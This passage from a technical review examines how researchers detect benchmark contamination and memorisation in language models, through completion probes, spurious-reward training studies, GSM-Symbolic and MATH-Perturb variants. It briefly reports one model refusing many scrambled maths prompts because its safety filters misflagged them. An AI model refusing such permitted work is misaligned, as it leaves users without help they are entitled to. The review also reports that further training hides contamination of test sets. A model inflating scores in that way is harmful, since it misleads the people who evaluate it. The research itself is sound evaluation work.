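Exact completions are also better evidence of a leak than right answers, because a model can sometimes guess the missing part of a question or hit on a small whole number by luck. Wu and colleagues compare Qwen's 53.6% of right answers from 60% of the text with Llama-3.1-8B's 2.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% correctly even when it saw the whole problem. The Instruct version, which got 15.0% right from 60% of the text, is a fairer comparison. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 7% of the complete problems correctly, so its score had little room to drop when the text was cut. Its 54.6% rate of exact completion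 on MATH-500 is much harder to explain without a leak.

That rate is much higher than any Xu and colleagues found for MATH-500 in web text. Wu and colleagues mention one likely source, GitHub repositories that contain benchmark problems and their official solutions. Exact search may also miss formulas written in a different notation on a web page.

Similar probing still works on much newer models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) showed that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce known fixes or task text from the coding benchmark.

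### Random rewards that raised scores

Wu and colleagues ran their test to explain a surprising result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, but replaced the usual reward with weaker or meaningless ones. The gains on MATH-500 were:

| Reward of 1 goes to | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
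| Answers that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The same meaningless rewards barely improved Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, the meaningless rewards changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards worked clearly better.

Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, so their effects should cancel out. In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the net effect to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that blocks further pushes once a token's probability has moved too far in one update. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a limit of 20%:

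- A token with probability 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Below 0.4, clipping blocks pushes down but not up, and above 0.6 it does the reverse, so the token stays near 0.5.
- A token with probability 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit never applies. The token gets help when it falls but meets no resistance when it rises, and it drifts upwards.

Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time. The dispute is about what that was in Qwen's case.

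Shao and colleagues point to Qwen's habit of writing Python in its solutions, although it can't run the code. The untrained model did this in 65% of its answers, and spurious rewards raised the share above 90%. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. The increase in code explains only part of the gain, because at those rates a model that used code in every answer would score 60.9%, whereas random rewards raised Qwen's score from 49.4% to 70.8%.

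**Stored answers.** Wu and colleagues argue that random rewards led Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. To test this they needed problems that no model could have seen, so they wrote a program that generates them. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in calculations of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step example is:

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

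A model almost never gets every decimal right, so a reward of 1 or 0 would give it nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8586 scores almost 1. An answer of 8500 scores 0.495 because it loses the whole first half of the score for being off by more than 1, and about 0.005 for being off by 1%.

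Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 calculations and tested it on 300 others, in separate runs with five-step and ten-step problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Inverted rewards, which favoured wrong answers, quickly ruined its results.

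The experiment shows that random rewards don't teach arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that recall caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two test sets differ in more than contamination. Long decimal calculations need precision at every step, and a model has no strong habit that would produce it. If random rewards only reinforce existing habits, they could fail on these calculations even if Qwen had never been trained on MATH-500.

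Wu and colleagues' measurements suggest a third cause, the format of the prompt. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its official chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Wu and colleagues measured 50.6% on MATH-500 with this template and 72.2% without it. Training with random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, about what it already scored without the template. Wu and colleagues attribute the higher score to recall, but dropping the template also raised the model's score on MinervaMath from 9.2% to 14.7%, and the model could complete almost none of those problems from memory.

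Prompts alone can have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a companion post by Shao and colleagues, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. In a review of several such papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a training method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat alternatives that need no training, such as showing the model worked examples.

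### Looking for the stored answers inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined a copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on spurious rewards. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On MATH-500, perplexity fell during training for the answers but rose for the full text, which includes the problem. In Llama and OLMo models, both rose. Yan and colleagues interpret this to mean that the Qwen model takes a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer, at the expense of general language ability.

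Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time, to see where the improvement came from. This recovered much of the gain up to layer 20 but abruptly stopped working at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the retrieval and later layers adapt to it. Llama showed no such pattern. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers of Qwen, they could raise or lower its score on the contaminated benchmarks.

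This is good evidence that a specific part of the network produces the gain, but weaker evidence that the gain is recall. Yan and colleagues counted a MATH-500 problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, so their count would also include answers that improved because of their presentation. They attribute the small gains on LiveMathBench to presentation, because the same problems improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards.

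*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama models with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string followed an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper concludes more broadly that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates then reinforce, and that the effect depends on the starting model.

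*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists code, contamination and model strength as competing explanations for the gains from random rewards, and calls the question open. The studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings, and several causes could act together. The evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500 is far stronger than the evidence that this memorisation explains the gains.

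Leakage affects some of the reinforcement-learning results described earlier. Training a Qwen2.5-Math model on the sail problem raised its score on MATH-500, but part of that gain may be recall of leaked test problems. The fall in test@256 that Chen, Zheng and colleagues reported is less likely to be due to leakage, because it also appeared on MinervaMath.

### Leaks that later training hides

Wu and colleagues report that, given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the problems, and Qwen3-14B, the same model after further training, completed 7.4%. Both solved 74.0% of the full problems. Further training teaches a model to reply to a user instead of continuing the user's text, so a low completion rate after that training doesn't rule out a leak.

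Wang, Li and colleagues found the same weakness in other tests. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model, and kept the other half unseen. The model's average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after fine-tuning on clean data alone. They then trained it with GRPO on clean problems and applied ten detection methods to its own solutions from before and after GRPO.

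| Detection method | AUROC before GRPO | AUROC after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% |

The model kept most of the advantage it had gained from leaked problems. After GRPO it scored 45.5%, against 40.5% for a model trained only on clean data at both stages. After a longer run of 156 steps, the detection tests that use no reference model, including the loss test, performed close to chance.

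Clipping was again the cause. When Wang, Li and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the loss test's AUROC fell by 2.2 points instead of 14.2. They argue that clipping mostly blocks updates from unusual solutions, which are more common on unseen problems, so the model becomes more confident on those problems and the gap to the leaked ones closes. Four more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the leak.

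Leaks that occur late in training are even harder to find. Wang, Li and colleagues took models that could already reason at length and fine-tuned them on benchmark questions and worked solutions. Scores rose sharply, but almost every detection method did no better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on similar questions they hadn't seen.

Reinforcement learning on test questions leaves little trace. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) exposed Qwen2-7B to MATH-500 equally often through fine-tuning and through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning, which trains on the reference solutions, left a far stronger signal. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead checks whether reinforcement learning changed how often the model solves a suspect problem. This requires a copy of the model from before that training, which outsiders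 rarely have.

*Finding Memo* proposes measuring memorisation by controlling the data used to train and test a model. It fine-tunes Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic problems whose names are either all different or repeated, and tests it on both kinds. Training and testing on different names gave the largest gain, 4.8%, and training on repeated names helped little with new ones. However, the paper's summary reports that gains were largest where memorisation could help, which contradicts the first result. Models can also memorise things other than names, so the method does not yet provide a usable measure.

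Someone who has only the finished model can't rely on any of these tests to show that a benchmark stayed out of the training data. They can instead evaluate the model on newly written parallel benchmarks such as GSM1k, or on known problems altered so that a memorised answer is wrong.

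## Variants that change the wording or numbers but keep the method

Researchers can test for recall without a record of the training data by changing the names, numbers or wording of a known problem while keeping its method. A model with a general method should solve the variant about as often as the original. If the change also alters the correct answer, as new numbers usually do, a memorised answer will be wrong. Researchers can also compare each variant with its original, which they can't do with newly written problems such as GSM1k.

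### From a problem to a template

Most of these tests start from a template, a problem with gaps where its details used to be. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, print one about a cook who peels and sautés shrimps. It has four parts:

- The text, with gaps for the cook's name, the food, the number peeled per minute (N1), the number in each batch (N2), the minutes each batch takes (T) and the total.
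- The allowed values: N1 from 4 to 15, N2 from 20 to 50 in steps of 5, T from 5 to 20, and the total from 60 to 200 in steps of 10.
- The conditions: N1 and N2 must both divide the total exactly.
- The solution: time = total/N1 + (total/N2) × T.

A program draws values at random from lists, rejects any draw that breaks a condition, fills the gaps in the question and works out the answer. If a cook peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 15 + 3 × 10 = 45 minutes. If the cook peels 5 a minute and sautés 20 in 8 minutes, 140 shrimps take 28 + 7 × 8 = 84 minutes. The program would reject a total of 150 with batches of 20, because that makes seven and a half batches. The lists allow 2,096 valid sets of numbers even if the name and the food stay the same.

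### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) wrote templates for 100 GSM8K test problems and generated 50 variants from each, making 50 new versions of the 100-problem test. They checked that the original values met each template's conditions and gave the original answer, and they read ten samples per template. They then tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved examples before every question.

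The table gives the accuracy of five of the models. The last three columns come from harder or longer versions of the same templates.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
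| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names in GSM8K problems, average scores stayed close to those on the originals. Changing only the numbers lowered scores, and changing both lowered them further. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the high end of the 50 variant scores. They suggested that some GSM8K test problems had leaked into the training data. They also found the variation in scores between versions of the same test striking. Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst versions differed by more than 12 points.

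Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on templated problems with added clauses. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. The second takes 25% off bills above $10, which brings it to $18. Accuracy fell faster with each added clause, and the researchers thought this was consistent with models matching patterns.

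These problems no longer keep the original method, though, so a drop in accuracy is natural. The number of steps also grows unevenly. The phone problem takes four calculations in its basic form, seven with one added clause, and eight with two, plus a comparison with $10.

Some variants add a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points on questions like this one.

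Solved examples did not reliably help. Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved variants of a question, then asked another variant with an irrelevant clause added. Llama 3 8B's score stayed about the same, although some weaker models did much better.

From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. In their conclusion, they wrote slightly more cautiously that the models' reasoning "may be more akin to sophisticated pattern matching".

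### The 2026 re-evaluation

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, May 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the 25 models, using problems with new names and numbers. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change in performance from the original problems.

**Sampling error.** A test of 100 problems is a small sample. If a model solves 90% of problems of some kind, its score on 100 of them will vary from sample to sample with a standard error of

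√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points.

If a model's true accuracy is 90%, about one in twenty 100-problem tests would give a score below 84% or above 96%. A model could therefore score 90% on the originals and 86% on the variants without having memorised anything. Drawing 50 variants per problem makes the variant average more precise, but the original score is still based on 100 answers. Cutting its standard error to one percentage point would take 900 original problems. According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, the standard methods for calculating error bars usually make them far too narrow on benchmarks this small.

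Sampling error also accounts for the spread between versions of the test, according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts critique of GSM-Symbolic. Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% across the 50 versions. If each answer is treated as an independent draw, its scores should have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. The actual figure was 3.0, so the scores varied less than expected from chance alone.

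Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong standard for a model that understands a problem. Such a model, they argue, should solve either every renamed version of the problem or none, whereas Gemma 2 9B solved some but not others. This is a good argument about changed names, but changed numbers can also cause arithmetic errors even when a model understands the problem. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

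**The mixed-effects model.** The 50 variants of the shrimp problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the problem hard will tend to fail many of them. Długosz and colleagues allowed for this with the following model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + d × V

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The baseline b varies by template, so that some problems can be harder than others. V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and d is the shift shared by all templates. The name "mixed-effects" refers to this combination of a shared effect and varying baselines. If d halves the odds, a model that solves an original problem 90% of the time solves its variant 82% of the time.

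To see whether d depended on a few unusual templates, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, with repeats, and fitted the model again. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They called an effect significant if d kept the same sign in at least 97.5% of the fits.

Accuracy was lower on the variants than on the originals for 19 of the 20 models, with an average drop of 5.3 points across all 20. But every model was tested on the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than their variants, every model would show a drop. Testing 20 models also makes it more likely that at least one drop will appear significant by chance. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for multiple testing, only the drop in phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant.

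A non-significant result does not show there is no effect. Gemma 2 27B's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%, which was not significant, but the 95% interval for the change in its odds of a right answer ran from a sevenfold cut to an 81% increase. The 100 templates were too few to rule out either a large loss or a gain.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported a score of 74.6% for Llama 3 8B on the variants, whereas Długosz and colleagues measured 47.4%. Mirzadeh and colleagues also list 74.6% for the Instruct version, which looks like a copying error.

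The variants used systematically larger numbers than the original problems. One original problem has 62 toys and an answer of 14, but its template draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200, so it can't produce the original problem. The critique in ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 percentage points.

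Długosz and colleagues measured each question's digit load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. The problem about Mara's pens, with 12, 5 and 15, has a load of 2.95, and making each number ten times larger would add 3. Under the original prompt, four of the eight models that had shown a significant change made more errors on questions with a higher load. When the mixed-effects model included this load, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant for four of the eight.

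Arithmetic errors probably do not explain the whole drop in accuracy on the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations that Gemma 2 9B wrote out and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If each solution has four calculations and errors are independent, 95.7% of solutions to the original problems would contain no arithmetic errors, compared with 93.4% for the variants. This difference would account for 2.3 points of the 7.9-point drop.

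Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models the same questions but rewrote the solved examples that preceded each question in four new formats. Two formats used ordinary text, one of them with headings for the given quantities and the goal. The other two asked for a short Python program, which was then run. For five of the eight models, the difference in accuracy between originals and variants was no longer significant under any of the four formats. The table gives accuracy on the originals and then on the variants for four of the models.

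| Model | Original format | Text with headings | Simple Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% / 39.7% | 63.0% / 46.0% | 63.0% / 66.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% / 61.1% | 72.0% / 71.2% | 68.0% / 65.8% |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% / 75.1% | 78.0% / 77.7% | 75.0% / 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% / 47.4% | 16.0% / 13.2% | 48.0% / 55.1% |

The drop in phi-2 remained after the rewording but disappeared when Python did the arithmetic, which suggests that the model is weak at arithmetic. The text formats caused Llama 3 8B to give many empty answers, and its gap between 16.0% and 13.2% is weak evidence about memorisation. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the models were reproducing patterns from training.

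The disappearance of the other effects is weaker evidence than it looks. Długosz and colleagues retested only models that had shown a significant drop, and a group chosen this way tends to include some whose drop was partly due to chance. A new format might also interfere with recall of a stored solution, so the change in results doesn't rule out memorisation.

The re-evaluation undermines the claim that changing names and numbers exposes a general failure of reasoning. But it did not test the addition of irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops, or include any of OpenAI's models. All the models it covered have fewer than 30 billion weights and date from 2024 or earlier.

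### Irrelevant clauses, tested again

The irrelevant-clause result has a different weakness, because some clauses may be relevant. A reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions the five small kiwis if they still count. Another question asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini both subtracted the donated items first and answered $39.

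*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 on GPT-4o, which was in the original study, and on two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant clauses, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to write clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, 945 of which were usable. Accuracy on these questions fell by almost as much as in the original study.

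The researchers then had GPT-5.5 sort the clauses and kept only the 117 it judged truly irrelevant, such as "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls". On those questions the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the models had mostly been guessing sensibly at what the questioner meant.

This explains part of the original result, but the filter was probably too strict. It removed a question for containing "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", although a careful reader would know to use the current price. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the sorting instead, it kept 36% of the clauses, three times as many as GPT-5.5, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero, which strengthens the conclusion. However, either filter could have removed the clauses most likely to mislead a pattern-matching model.

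Some of the original failures are hard to explain as reasonable readings of the question. One question asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. This mistake fits a memorised link between the word "inflation" and a percentage change.

### New numbers without hand-written templates

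Writing templates by hand is slow, which is one reason why GSM-Symbolic has only 100. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, automated the work in June 2026. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model turns a solved problem into a formula, and a program checks that the formula gives the original answer.
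2. The model lists which numbers can change and proposes new ones.
3. The program puts the new numbers into the formula to get the new answer.
4. The model names the phrases that need to change, and the program replaces exactly those.

In the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips, changing 48 friends to 30 and "half as many" to "a fifth as many" changes the answer from 72 to 30 + 30/5 = 36. If a quantity appears in several places, leaving the old number in one of them would make the recomputed answer wrong.

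Barker and colleagues started from 1,885 GSM8K problems that OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had solved, and kept the 732 variants that passed all their checks.

| Model | 2,000 original GSM8K problems | 732 variants | Drop as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

The reported drops overstate the effect because they are measured from 100%, the score of GPT-OSS on the problems it had solved. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 4 had not solved all of those problems, so some of their failures may not be due to the new numbers.

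Even for GPT-OSS, 100% is too high a baseline. Suppose a model always solves 90 problems out of 100 and solves each of the other ten half the time. It gets about 95 right in one run, but if it tried those same 95 again, it would get only about 92.5 right. Its accuracy on those 95 would appear to drop by 2.6 points, from 100% to 97.4%, even though the problems had not changed.

GPT-OSS lost much more than that, so the new numbers probably did lower its accuracy. On MAWPS and MultiArith, which contain shorter, more regular word problems, no model lost more than 3.4 points. Barker and colleagues take this to mean that long and varied wording makes number changes harder for models to handle. Such wording also makes it harder to produce correct variants. Their checks kept only 39% of the GSM8K variants, compared with more than 93% in the other two collections, and some faulty questions may still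 have passed.

### Searching for the hardest variants

Random sampling can miss the variants on which a model fails. In May 2026, Mondorf and colleagues introduced a search for them called logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS). The search requires measuring how difficult a variant is for a particular model, so they collect 200 of the model's correct solutions to other variants of the same template and average its internal activations over each solution. A new solution counts as a sign of difficulty if its activations lie far from those of the correct solutions, relative to how much the correct ones differ from one another.

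The search starts from one variant and changes one detail at a time. A quick calculation on the question text picks out promising candidates, which the model then answers so that the program can measure their difficulty. The search keeps the 16 hardest and repeats for 15 rounds. Every candidate meets the template's conditions, so the solution method stays the same.

The table shows how far accuracy fell below each model's score on the original GSM8K problems.

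| Model | Random variants | Variants found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 points | 17.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.2 points | 9.0 points |

Llama 3.1 70B held up best of the models they tested, losing only 2.3 points on the variants from the search.

These figures show how unreliable a model can be, but they are weak evidence of memorisation. The shrimp template allows 2,096 sets of numbers, so a model that solved 99% of them would still fail on about 21, and the search is designed to find those failures. Mondorf and colleagues found that solutions with a medium difficulty score typically contained small arithmetic errors, while those with the highest scores often went badly wrong. Only the second group casts doubt on the model's method.

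They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on variants it had failed, then tested it on templates it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of the failures, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third. This gain suggests that the model did more than store the training problems, though all the templates come from GSM8K and share its style. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found less transfer. When they fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, it improved slightly on such problems and got worse on problems with two.

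### Scrambled competition problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, changed the text of AIME problems in 13 ways and left the mathematics and the answers alone. Some changes keep the text readable, such as putting "not not" in front of adjectives and numbers. Others reverse the words, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text into a grid. To write "FIND PRIME" as a vertical snake in three rows, for example, one goes down the first column, up the second and down the third:

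| | | |
|---|---|---|
| F | R | I |
| I | P | M |
| N | D | E |

For every change that needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule. The model had to recover the problem before solving it.

Among commercial models, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer many of the altered prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to get round them. Open models did much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with average losses of 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B.

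Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to standard formatting, but their results for each type of change support a narrower claim. All the models did relatively well with double negations, swapped opposites and renamed terms, the changes most like ordinary rewording. The open models' accuracy collapsed on text that breaks words into separate letters, and Qwen3 scored 0% on some of these tasks. Language models process fragments of words rather than letters, so the open models may have failed at decoding the text, before they reached any mathematics.

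Grids were also hard for a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 99% on AIME 2024 problems written as a horizontal snake, which keeps most words intact, but 65% on the vertical version. Qwen3 scored 16% on the horizontal version and close to 1% on the vertical one.

To study the effect of long working without the decoding, Golikov and colleagues gave models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, which had 7 to 120 billion weights, did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. Attention is the mechanism that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. In the subset of these models where it was measured, 10–16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers went to the earlier problems. The problems' text was unaltered, so changed wording can't have caused the loss of accuracy.

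The benchmark can also miss memorisation because the original answer stays correct after every change. A model that decodes the text and recognises an old AIME problem can still give a stored answer. A high score shows that a model can cope with strange text, but not that it worked the problem out.

### Altered formulas

Word problems test reading as well as mathematics. ASyMOB, a benchmark from the Ramanujan Machine project, contains only symbolic problems, such as integrals, limits and differential equations. It has 17,092 problems, made by altering a much smaller set of originals. Some alterations add numbers or symbols to a formula. Others insert an expression equal to 1, such as sin²x + cos²x, which changes how the formula looks but not its value.

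Success rates fell by up to 70% on some types of alteration, and the project attributes this to memorised patterns. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most advanced models in the test, lost much less. Adding an expression equal to 1 tests method more fairly than changing the numbers, because a model with a general method can simplify the expression away. But it still adds a step, so a weaker model may fail because the problem is longer.

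When the project also let models run Python, some weaker models improved by more than 30% on altered problems, which suggests that much of their loss came from mistakes in algebra rather than from choosing the wrong method. The strongest models gained little.

### Telling recall from other failures

Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between these causes, so researchers have to look at the responses. Suppose a model correctly answers 45 to the original problem about Mara's pens. It then gets the variant in which Mara buys 7 packs of 12 and gives away 20, so the correct answer is 64.

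| Response to the variant | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Stored answer to the original | Try more numbers and see whether 45 comes back |
| 12 × 7 = 74, then 74 − 20 = 54 | Arithmetic slip | Have a program do the sums |
| Sound working but no final answer | The model reached its length limit | Raise the limit |
| 64, but marked wrong | The scoring program misread the answer | Read the response |
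| A refusal | Safety training or filters | Count refusals separately |
| 64 | General method or memorised pattern | Alter the problem so that the pattern fails |

Length limits and scoring errors can seriously distort results for models that write long solutions. Barker and colleagues warn that these problems may explain some of the apparent failures in their results. Golikov and colleagues counted every response that reached their limit of about 32,000 tokens as wrong. A model that uses thousands of tokens to decode a grid is more likely to reach that limit, whatever its skill at mathematics.

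Arithmetic slips are easier to isolate, because a correct formula with a wrong product shows that the model chose the right method. Correct arithmetic in a wrong formula is better evidence of a memorised pattern, as in the kiwi answer, where 44 + 58 + 83 does equal 185. The correct answer 64 in the last row of the table doesn't show whether the model solved the problem or applied the memorised rule for packs, because that rule also gives 64. A variant can detect the rule only if the original method fails on it, as it does on the altered problems in MATH-Perturb.

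## Variants that make the original method fail

Changing a problem's numbers or wording tests whether a model has only memorised the answer, but not whether it can tell when its method applies. A model can learn a procedure, carry it out correctly with any numbers, and still use it on problems where that procedure gives the wrong result. For example, Peng and colleagues found models that accepted Pythagoras' theorem for triangles without a right angle.

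To expose this kind of memorisation, researchers write changed-method variants, which look almost the same as a known problem but need a different solution.

### How MATH-Perturb alters a problem

For MATH-Perturb, twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote a simple and a hard variant of problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still solves the simple variant but fails on the hard one. Both variants had to stay as close as possible to the original text and have a new answer. A second annotator checked each answer, and Huang and colleagues reviewed every problem on which o1-mini and the annotators disagreed.

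One original problem is to find the range of y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1), the set of values y can take. The numerator factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so y = x + 2 except at x = −1, where the formula divides by zero. The line y = x + 2 has height 1 there, so the range is every number except 1.

The simple variant changes the denominator to x + 2. The same cancellation gives y = x + 1 with a gap at x = −2, so the range is every number except −1.

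The hard variant changes the denominator to x. Nothing cancels, and dividing through gives y = x + 3 + 2/x. Since x + 2/x is at least 2√2 for positive x and at most −2√2 for negative x, the range is every number up to 3 − 2√2 (about 0.17) and every number from 3 + 2√2 (about 5.83) upwards.

Huang and colleagues print an answer from GPT-4o that handles the hard variant like the others. It notes that y grows without limit in both directions, rules out x = 0, and answers "every number except 0". But y does equal 0, at x = −1, and it never takes any value between 0.17 and 5.83. (Their illustration contains a slip of its own. It gives −1 and −2, the excluded values of x, as the numbers missing from the first two ranges.)

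### Results for 18 models

The models had to write out their reasoning and could not run code, because a brute-force search program would have solved many of the problems. The table gives the accuracy of eight of the models.

| Model | Original | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
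| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Huang and colleagues highlight drops from the simple to the hard variants of 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Sampling error can't explain these drops, since a score near 78% on 279 problems has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

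The simple variants give the clearest evidence that models memorised training problems. On problems from MATH's training split, MetaMath-13B's score fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple variants, but it did not fall on problems from the test split. Most of the model's success on the training problems therefore depended on their exact numbers.

### What the wrong answers looked like

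To see why models failed, Huang and colleagues looked at problems where a model solved the original or the simple variant but not the hard one. These made up 20–47% of the problems, depending on the model. Weaker models often made general mistakes, such as slips in algebra or missed cases. The researchers also read 20 errors from each of two stronger models, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation.

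In one of these problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them give presentations. The original question is how likely the three are to sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the presenters speak in a fixed order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still sit in consecutive seats, but the second speaker must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36.

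Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for the three people sitting together but not for their order, and answered 1/12. Over 20 attempts it answered correctly half the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind. So the model could solve the variant but sometimes answered the familiar question instead.

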